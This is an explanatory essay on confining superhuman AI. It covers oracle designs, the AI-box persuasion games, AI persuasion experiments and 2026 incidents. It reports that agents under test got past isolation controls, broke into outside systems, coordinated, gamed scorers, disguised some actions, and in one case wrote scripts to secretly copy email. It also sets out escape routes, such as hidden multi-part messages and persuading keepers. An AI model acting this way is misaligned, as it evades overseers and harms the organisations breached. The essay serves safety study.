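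Armstrong and O'Rourke tested another limitation with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the prediction was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have made in private plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have made 6 in private and the oracle publicly predicted 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

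The network learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. By the same formula, a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true exactly. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in public would therefore have learned to predict 10.5, raising the company's profit from 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this.

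For some questions, people need a prediction of what would happen without the oracle's answer. If they ask how many people an epidemic will kill, they want to know what will happen if nobody heeds the warning, so that they can prevent those deaths. Such a prediction is less useful for next year's share prices, because everyone will act on the forecast.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a fixed list of replies, in the extreme case only yes or no. The keepers try to make sure that no reply on the list could lead to the oracle's escape. For more general answers, they could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

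The reward in this design can depend on what happens after people act. Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. If *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one the oracle chose, the reward is

*R = (N − r) / (N − 1)*

The best company earns 1, the second best earns 0.75, and the worst earns nothing.

This design can handle questions that an automated scorer could not. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the example of choosing among research projects. The keepers fund the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better, in their own impression, its choice turned out. This is closer to the advice Vinge had in mind, but people have to write the list of options first. The oracle could choose the best of ten power-station designs by human engineers, but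 it could not invent anything itself. This restriction prevents it from hiding an escape route in a design of its own.

The design is weakest where people hearing an answer can make it true. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names, it can name almost any share and be right. Good questions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke called "top answer preserving", have the same best answer whether or not people hear it.

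Short answers can also add up to a long message. Suppose the keepers are confident that any five-bit message is safe. Five bits can distinguish only 32 possibilities, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and give the reward before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that frees them both. A single oracle could also spread such a message over a series of questions, unless it cares only about its next reward, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one message from more than a million.

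The keepers also have to estimate how short a dangerous message can be, for a machine that may understand people better than they do. Vinge saw the same weakness in any attempt to screen its advice. A yes-or-no oracle largely avoids the problem as long as the keepers ask only questions where neither answer is ruinous.

### A machine that receives its reward inside the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, describes a machine that can write freely to a human reader but gains nothing from what happens afterwards. The machine, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward.

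An advanced system of this kind would ordinarily have reason to take control of its own reward and to disable anyone who might interfere. To remove that reason, Cohen and colleagues put the computer running BoMAI in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Opening the door to leave ends the episode, and BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward within the current episode. It can therefore affect the outside world only after it has collected all the reward it seeks.

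BoMAI learns from a second person, a mentor. At the start of each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has a limited amount to learn, and it consults the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expected it to do far better, since it would draw every possible conclusion from its observations. They thought that, given enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the disease.

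The operator has to reward a proposal before anyone outside can try it. BoMAI is therefore rewarded for proposals that look good to the operator, which may not be the ones that work. This suits questions that a person can judge on the spot, such as whether an argument is sound. For a new drug or a power station, the operator may leave with a persuasive but harmful design. BoMAI gains nothing from the harm, so it should produce such designs less often than a confined AI that is trying to escape, but the people who build the design will still need to check it.

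The argument also depends on BoMAI understanding its situation correctly. If its most probable model of the world wrongly implied that outside events could affect its reward, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and colleagues chose its possible models with this problem in mind, and argued that it probably becomes unambitious after enough experience, but it may not be unambitious before then.

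Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues called it "not remotely tractable". They hoped that engineers could carry its safety features over to a practical machine, but a practical machine would only approximate the calculations in the proof.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues have tried to build the indifference into the machine's training. They first set out their plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes a "Scientist AI" that would model how the world works and answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no built-in awareness of its own situation and no lasting goals that could drive actions or long-term plans. The paper compares the design to earlier AI oracles.

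*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its approach with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had its own aims. The paper proposes training the machine so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. The machine's central part, the Predictor, should be able to forecast what a liar or a thief will do without lying or stealing, much as a detective can.

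They think current training methods produce unwanted aims in two ways. Models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages the models to influence people. Scientist AI has a separate remedy for each problem.

The developers label the training data according to who said what, to keep the Predictor from simply imitating people. If a company claims that its product is safe, the system records as fact only that the company made the claim. The Predictor must separately assign a probability that the product is safe. It has to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation is that what they wrote is true. Users then ask it whether a statement is true, not what a person would say about it.

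Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training to keep the Predictor from learning to influence events through its answers. The developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. They also may not choose between two versions by comparing how well each predicted once in use, because that would favor a version that made its own predictions come true. They can add later events to the data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

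The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or lets another program carry out an action, the Predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. If the increase is above a set limit, the system gives no answer. Vinge's objection depends on the keepers not knowing whether a piece of advice is safe, and the Predictor would give them an honest estimate of that.

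The keepers still need a reason to trust the estimate. Bengio and colleagues offered a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

They first group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if one Predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

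They expect *R* to be tiny because a Predictor that conceals a harmful plan must underestimate the danger in mutually consistent ways across many related questions, and few of the possible patterns of error would do that. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

The inequality is simple, but the argument depends on the sizes of *C* and *R*, for which the paper gives reasons but no measurements. A critic could reply that training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if whatever makes a system good at predicting also tends to give it aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues allowed for such accidental effects, but the bound holds only if they are limited. They also listed requirements for labelling the data without giving a finished method for doing it.

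Even if the bound holds, it covers only danger from hidden aims in the Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, trick questions, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or several Predictors working together. An honest Predictor could approve a disastrous blueprint because its data contained no sign of the danger. *AI Safety* (September 2026) therefore places Scientist AI within a wider system of safeguards and recommends supplementing the Predictor's estimates with different and partly independent controls.

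### Drexler's services without a single agent

In 1986, Drexler also proposed using several different safeguards for AI. He later questioned whether there would be one superhuman mind to guard. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, an idea he developed in a long report in 2019. He said he had discussed AI safety with his doctoral supervisor, Marvin Minsky, around 1990 and had only recently written up those ideas.

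Drexler started from how people produce AI. Research and development produces systems that each perform some task in limited time with limited resources. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, and developers are automating more of them. AI could therefore improve AI faster and faster without any one machine trying to make itself more intelligent. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". These would include the service of developing new services, so they could cover any task that people wanted done.

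Drexler gave the example of a superhuman translator. Knowing chemistry, history and human motives would help it translate a chemistry book well, and a very good translator might know almost everything about the world. But it would still only turn one string of text into another, and Drexler did not think it made sense to call that an agent. He also described what he called an oracle, a service that could predict how people would feel about a proposed action, and suggested that systems making plans should consult it.

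Bostrom had already argued against relying on many separate programs, because the tasks in a modern economy are too varied and change too often for anyone to write special software for them all. There would therefore be great demand for one system that could learn any of them. Drexler answered by separating learning from competence. The same general learning method could produce one system that translates and another that does chemistry, and neither would need the other's abilities. He doubted that "learn everything about the world" was a coherent task, because it is unclear what one would reward the system for.

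Drexler's proposal does not exclude agents. He counted a self-driving car as one, since it has to plan and act. He expected agents to have limited tasks, and systems for high-level planning to offer several options to people, who would not want to give up the power to decide. He worried more about what those people would do with the services than about the machines' own aims. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that he did not mean to dismiss concerns about agents and took their importance for granted.

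The services have less opportunity to plan an escape than the confined machine Vinge described. A translator that handles one book at a time and keeps nothing afterwards does not have years alone to devise a plan. But a planning service would still give advice that people could not fully check. Bostrom saw another problem with "tools", software that works out the best course of action and displays it without acting. He wrote that if the software searches widely enough for a plan, it may find one that begins with acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt.

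*Tools want to become agents* adds that when people ask a tool for the best way to use their resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The people could refuse, but the suggestion would be sincere, and they might be giving up a better plan.

### Would oracles lose to systems that act?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people will turn oracles and tools into agents even if the machines never suggest it. Vinge had similarly argued that competition would favour machines without strict rules, but Branwen gave more detailed reasons why keeping a machine from acting as an agent would make it less capable.

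Part of the argument is economic. A person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If human decisions take up a share *h* of the total time, the process can speed up by a factor of at most *1/h*, even if the machine does everything else instantly. For example, if people account for half the delay in a stock-trading system, it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The faster the machine, the more its owner gains by removing the person, and Vinge's million-fold difference in speed would make that gain very large.

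The person may also stop being useful as a check. Branwen described "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they left most of the play to the programs and picked among the suggested moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click, were deciding more and more games. A person in this role adds delay and error. A slower process may still be worth accepting when the person is approving a dangerous machine's plans, because a mistake there could do more harm than losing a chess game.

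Branwen also argued that acting makes a machine more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same effort than one that receives a fixed set of data. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had contained. Branwen added that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than an oracle.

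That last point covers ability but not trust. A buyer who needs a reliable answer may prefer a machine that cannot act over one that can but chooses not to. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to continue.

AlphaGo's lesson may also apply less to systems with general knowledge of the world. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce unlimited practice for itself. Language models got much of their knowledge by predicting text people had already written, which is the kind of learning an oracle could do. But Branwen noted that GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, was already good at playing the part of an agent. A system that learns from the writing of people with plans can learn to produce plans. Bengio and colleagues want to label the training data partly to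 prevent this.

The market has so far mostly gone the way Branwen expected. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply in text, and users decided what to do with the answers. Within months, the company began to let it search the web and run programs. In 2025 OpenAI released versions that could operate a web browser and carry out multi-step tasks, and its competitors sold similar systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that companies make their AIs more like agents because users want it.

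The early chatbots only answered questions, but they were not oracles in the sense of these safety proposals. Their developers trained them on ratings from people who had read the answers, so the reward for an answer depended on its effect on a reader, whereas a counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

Competition may be less of a threat to an oracle that works as part of an agent, as the guardrail in Scientist AI would. A company could keep most of its agent's speed and usefulness, and give up only the actions that the Predictor rated too dangerous. The loss would depend on how often the Predictor blocked harmless actions and how long the agent waited for each estimate.

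## What have experiments and incidents shown about confinement?

Nobody has yet confined a superhuman machine, so all the evidence on Vinge's argument is indirect, and each kind tests different premises. In role-playing games, people have tried to talk a determined keeper into releasing them. Persuasion experiments measure how much an AI can change people's minds and whether people notice when it tells them something false. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside systems, which gives some evidence of how well developers can confine a machine and why it might break out.

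### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky started the games in 2002 to settle an argument. People kept suggesting that developers could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer, and he kept replying that a superhuman AI would persuade them to let it out. Nathan Russell could not imagine anything an AI could say that would persuade him, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat. Russell would play the gatekeeper for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay him $10 if he kept the AI in the box.

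Russell let Yudkowsky out. In July 2002 David McFadzean, who knew about the first result and still thought nothing could persuade him, played for $20 and also let Yudkowsky out. People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. By his own account, his record is three wins and two losses.

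If the games were honest, they refute the claim that no words could move a committed gatekeeper, but they are weak evidence of how often words would succeed. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three successes in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random. The first two gatekeepers favoured boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, while the last three seemed to Yudkowsky merely curious, and he admitted that the money tempted him.

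The stakes may also have affected the results. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that curiosity about Yudkowsky's methods had outweighed any interest in the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's losses in the two games that followed fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Another forum user argued that large bets make the game less realistic, because a player with money at risk has a reason to refuse even when the gatekeeper in the story might come to believe that releasing the AI was right.

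Nobody outside the games can judge the arguments, because both sides agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to stop critics from reading a transcript and claiming they would have resisted. He has said only that he used no special trick and did it "the hard way". Outsiders also can't tell whether his arguments would work on a trained keeper or relied on the artificial setting.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game make that setting quite unlike a guarded laboratory. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, though they may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer has to accept that the AI has supplied one. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* pointed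 out that a person facing a real AI could think about its proposal overnight and consult other clever people.

The rules also exclude the escape that Vinge described. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so accepting a blueprint for a device that would free the AI does not count as a loss. Vinge's keepers free their prisoner without deciding to, by following advice that seems useful. The games therefore test the stronger claim that a keeper who fully understands the decision can be talked into releasing the AI.

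Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", with a third person judging whether this had happened. That would be closer to Vinge's argument, but the judge, like the keepers, would have difficulty telling whether a gift was dangerous. The person playing the AI also could not design the gifts a superhuman machine might offer.

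Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports that the gatekeeper gave in. In *I played as AI in AI Box*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* thought the original game was trivially easy for any gatekeeper who actually wanted to win. Players choose whether to take part and whether to publish, so a success rate calculated from these reports would mean very little.

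Wins by the AI player are more informative than losses. If a human playing the AI can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to release it, a superhuman machine could presumably do so at least as often, but a human's failure doesn't show that the machine would fail. Even a small chance of success would matter if gatekeepers talked to the machine often. If each conversation carried an independent 1% risk of release, a hundred conversations would carry a risk of about 63%. One gatekeeper player who let the AI out still supported boxing, as a precaution that takes little effort and would work best on machines only modestly more intelligent than people.

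### How well AI persuades people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. This slightly weakens one objection to Vinge, that a confined AI would need to know a lot about its particular keepers to persuade them to release it. But changing a political opinion is much easier than winning release, and a keeper's fears or loyalties might matter more in that case.

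*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

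The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Shift beyond control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
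|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Members of the public who did best in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

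The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

Vinge's premise about speed involves a different advantage from the one seen in this experiment. His prisoner uses the time between messages to think, while the AI in the experiment used its speed to give the reader more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation but does not prove it. Keepers could probably remove much of this advantage by limiting message length. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle applies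 a far stricter limit. The experiment did not test whether extra thinking time would make a short message more persuasive.

Another result bears on the premise that keepers cannot tell safe advice from harmful advice. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive had also made them less accurate.

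The participants, however, were taking a paid survey and had little reason to check what they read. An engineer who halts the machine and spends a month examining its blueprint is better able to find a mistake. These results are good evidence that people judge an AI's claims badly in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence about how well keepers who follow a careful procedure would judge them.

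### From a donation to a released machine

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change what people do with their money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

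Releasing a dangerous machine is still very different from giving pennies to a well-known charity, which breaks no rule and costs the donor almost nothing. A trained keeper would have to break the central rule of the job, and might need a colleague's agreement. The keeper would also know that the speaker was an AI with a possible motive to deceive, whereas the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a machine.

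Participants who initially opposed the policy they discussed are slightly more comparable to a keeper. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported the policy, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. But opposing a policy in a survey is a much weaker commitment than a keeper's duty, and nobody knows how quickly the AI's success rate would fall as the commitment became stronger.

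Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This supports making keepers wait before they act on anything that would give the machine more access. But the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversations and months later, so the results don't show whether a night or a week would be long enough. If the AI could keep arguing during the wait, the effect might not fade at all. And a keeper who let the AI out during the first conversation could not reverse that by changing their mind later.

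None of these experiments tests whether an AI would want to escape, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot".

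Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

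This is some evidence for Vinge's unstated premise about motive. The agents needed only a goal that something outside their confinement seemed likely to serve, not a wish for freedom. Omohundro had expected machines to behave this way, but he argued that such behaviour would follow from almost any goal, and here the training may have encouraged it. OpenAI found that increasingly complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it.

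The agents' cooperation also suggests a risk in Drexler's proposal to have AI systems check one another. Many shared discoveries and divided up the work without being told to, much as Krueger had suspected computers would. But some refused to take part, and a few objected to what the others were doing.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had disguised some of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The investigators faced a milder form of the problem that Vinge's keepers have, with machines much slower than his prisoner.

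OpenAI attributed the incident to both the models' behaviour and missing safeguards. It had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and estimated with hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A team had noticed some early signs in May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had some of the information it needed for a tripwire but lacked an effective one.

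OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open.

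Chalmers worried that a machine might discover that its world was a simulation. These models instead mostly mistook the real world for part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it saw no deliberate attempt to escape. The company was judging its own models, and was still arranging for METR to review the incidents.

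None of these systems was superhuman in Vinge's sense, and unlike his prisoner, they had tools for running programs and acting on other computers. Their isolation was also imperfect, because of software flaws in one case and an open connection in the other. They did not have to persuade a keeper or hide anything in useful advice. The incidents show that confinement is hard to carry out, but they do not test a box without such flaws, whose only opening is a narrow channel for advice. Engineers can correct software flaws and open connections, but Vinge thought confinement would fail even without them.

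Later reports suggest that the problem extended beyond a few tests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, although that figure is not a count of escapes. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure had produced behaviour that keepers would reasonably take for the start of an escape.

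After another escape in September, OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for eleven days. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026), the company then concluded that developers should train their most advanced models without internet access. It built an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages for models to use instead. Anthropic objected that complex web research is hard to simulate faithfully offline, and that isolating the training systems would be difficult and expensive. If Anthropic is right, stricter isolation may produce less capable models, an effect Vinge also expected from strict built-in rules. The stored pages would also teach a model much about people, which Chalmers had wanted to keep from a confined machine. The offline world therefore protects better against hacking than against persuasion.

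## Why did Vinge turn to intelligence amplification, and did he think it safer?

Vinge expected bans, confinement and built-in rules to fail as ways of dealing with a superhuman mind separate from people, so he considered whether people could become the superhuman minds themselves. He noted that most discussions of superhuman intelligence assume an AI project, and he called this contrasting approach intelligence amplification.

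Vinge defined intelligence amplification (IA) broadly enough to include work already going on under other names. He thought that whenever people get better at finding or sharing information, they have in some sense gone beyond natural intelligence. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. That is still only a person with a useful tool, but his definition also extends to minds that no ordinary person could follow. His case for IA is most convincing for modest improvements, while nearly all his worries are about the most extreme ones.

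### Where the idea came from

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, asked whether machines could amplify people's intellect as engines had long amplified their physical power. He regarded intelligence as largely a matter of selection, or picking a good answer out of a great many possible ones. A person who can say what would count as a good answer can leave the search to a machine, and may get an answer they could never have found themselves. Such an amplifier is hard to tell from an AI, since the machine does most of the thinking.

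The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He was willing to concede that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future, but he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

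Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, paid as much attention to the person as to the computer. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. A longer report (Engelbart, 1962) listed four means of doing so: physical tools, language, methods and training. By this standard, anyone who can read and write is already augmented, and engineers should try to improve the trained person, tools and habits as a single system.

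Engelbart imagined a typewriter that printed in special ink, with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage the writer swept it over. This small convenience would let a writer rearrange old drafts quickly, put down thoughts in any order and sort them later, and so manage more complicated trains of thought. One new tool can therefore change much of what a person does, which makes it more plausible that dull-looking work on interfaces could have large effects, as Vinge believed. Engelbart, however, thought the human mind advances by small steps rather than leaps.

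Vinge's essay cites none of these three writers. He came to the subject through science fiction, and the essay's sources include his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966). Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described its hero as the first experimental subject, a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. The chimpanzee breaks out of a government laboratory, so Vinge was already writing about an amplified mind escaping confinement. The earliest story he knew of in which linking a brain to a computer amplifies intelligence was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962).

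Good had also anticipated IA in his 1965 paper, as Vinge found when he reread it for his 2003 annotations. Besides writing the famous passage about the ultraintelligent machine, Good had speculated that a symbiosis of people and machines might be an interim step towards such a machine. He had also proposed chess teams of a human and a computer, which Vinge had suggested in 1993 as a project for IA.

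### Why he thought it the easier road

Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. His main reason was that humans already exist, so the hardest part of development is over. IA adds to a working mind, while an AI project has to find out what people really are and then build all of that into a machine.

One can question both halves of this comparison. A superhuman machine may not have to be everything that people are. As Vinge mentioned, chess programs could already beat almost all humans by 1993, and they didn't think much like human players. Adding to a mind may also require the understanding that IA was supposed to make unnecessary. Vinge met this difficulty when he considered connecting a computer to the optic nerve, because engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system. IA's advantage is therefore clearest for tools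 that people use through their eyes, ears and hands, and much smaller for direct connections to the brain, which would join person and machine most closely.

Vinge also offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural, for something new developing by joining what is already there. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mutualism, organisms living together for their common benefit, is the great driving force of evolution.

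If Cairns-Smith was right, his theory supports Vinge's claim that the route can work, but it is a worrying precedent for safety. In the theory, the organic newcomers eventually no longer needed the crystals, which correspond to people in this comparison. Margulis's examples are more encouraging, since many of the partners are still together after more than a billion years, though usually because neither can live alone. An amplified mind might keep its human part only as long as that part was useful.

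Vinge did not want anyone to ignore AI research or cut its funding. He expected advances in AI and IA to help each other, and he wanted people to recognise that research on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI and potentially as wild. But if progress in IA also advances AI, a country that concentrates on IA brings a separate machine mind closer too. For IA to reach superhuman intelligence before such a machine does, it would have to be the quicker route as well as the easier one.

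### What he wanted researchers to try

Ordinary computer science departments could have begun the first group of projects at once. In one, people would help solve problems that engineers normally gave to machines alone. Vinge's example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best combination of many settings by repeatedly making small changes that improve the result. The program can get stuck on a combination that no small change improves, even when a better one exists. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search.

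He proposed something similar for art, where he wanted to combine human and computer abilities, not just save artists labour. He admired the work of Karl Sims, whose programs generated variations on a design while a person chose which ones would produce the next generation. He asked chess organisers to let teams of a person and a computer into at least some tournaments, hoping this would stimulate IA research as admitting computers had stimulated AI research. He also wanted people to be able to use computers and networks away from a desk, and he noted that companies were already spending heavily on this because it had clear commercial value.

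Decision-support systems, programs that supply managers with information and analysis, were popular at the time. Vinge counted them as IA but thought they might be too "oracular". He wanted them to be more symmetrical, with the user guiding the program as well as receiving information from it. For example, if a program only names a site for a company's new warehouse, it is oracular. In a more symmetrical system, the manager could object that the road there floods every spring, and the program would search again with that in mind.

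Vinge wanted people and programs to exchange more information because he was concerned about wasted human ability, not danger. Later designers of safe oracles recommended almost the opposite. A low-bandwidth oracle, for instance, can choose only from a short list of replies, which leaves it little room to manipulate its readers. Vinge's advice suited the software of 1993, which had no aims of its own. A superhuman partner with its own aims would have many chances to influence the user through such close exchange, and the user might find it hard to say afterwards whose idea a plan had been.

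Vinge's next project was groupware, software that helps a team work together over a local network. He suggested thinking of the team as a "combination organism" and inventing something like rules of order for it. The software might keep members focused on the task and separate their expertise from their egos. He recommended this only for teams with a common project, because in a political meeting the automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

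Vinge thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the Singularity first. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if their staff had been unable to get help from the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion boards. In his 2003 annotations, he asked whether a combination of humanity and its technology would be self-aware, and suggested that intelligence may need self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes.

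The second group of projects connected computers with living tissue:

- **Prosthetic limbs.** Engineers could already make devices that pass signals between nerves and silicon, and there was an obvious market for them.
- **Slow links to the brain.** Because people learn so flexibly, surgeons might not have to pick out exactly the right neurons. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose words from menus.
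- **Fast links through the optic nerve.** These might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.
- **Experiments on animal embryos.** If electrodes were present while the brain was forming, it might grow to use them.

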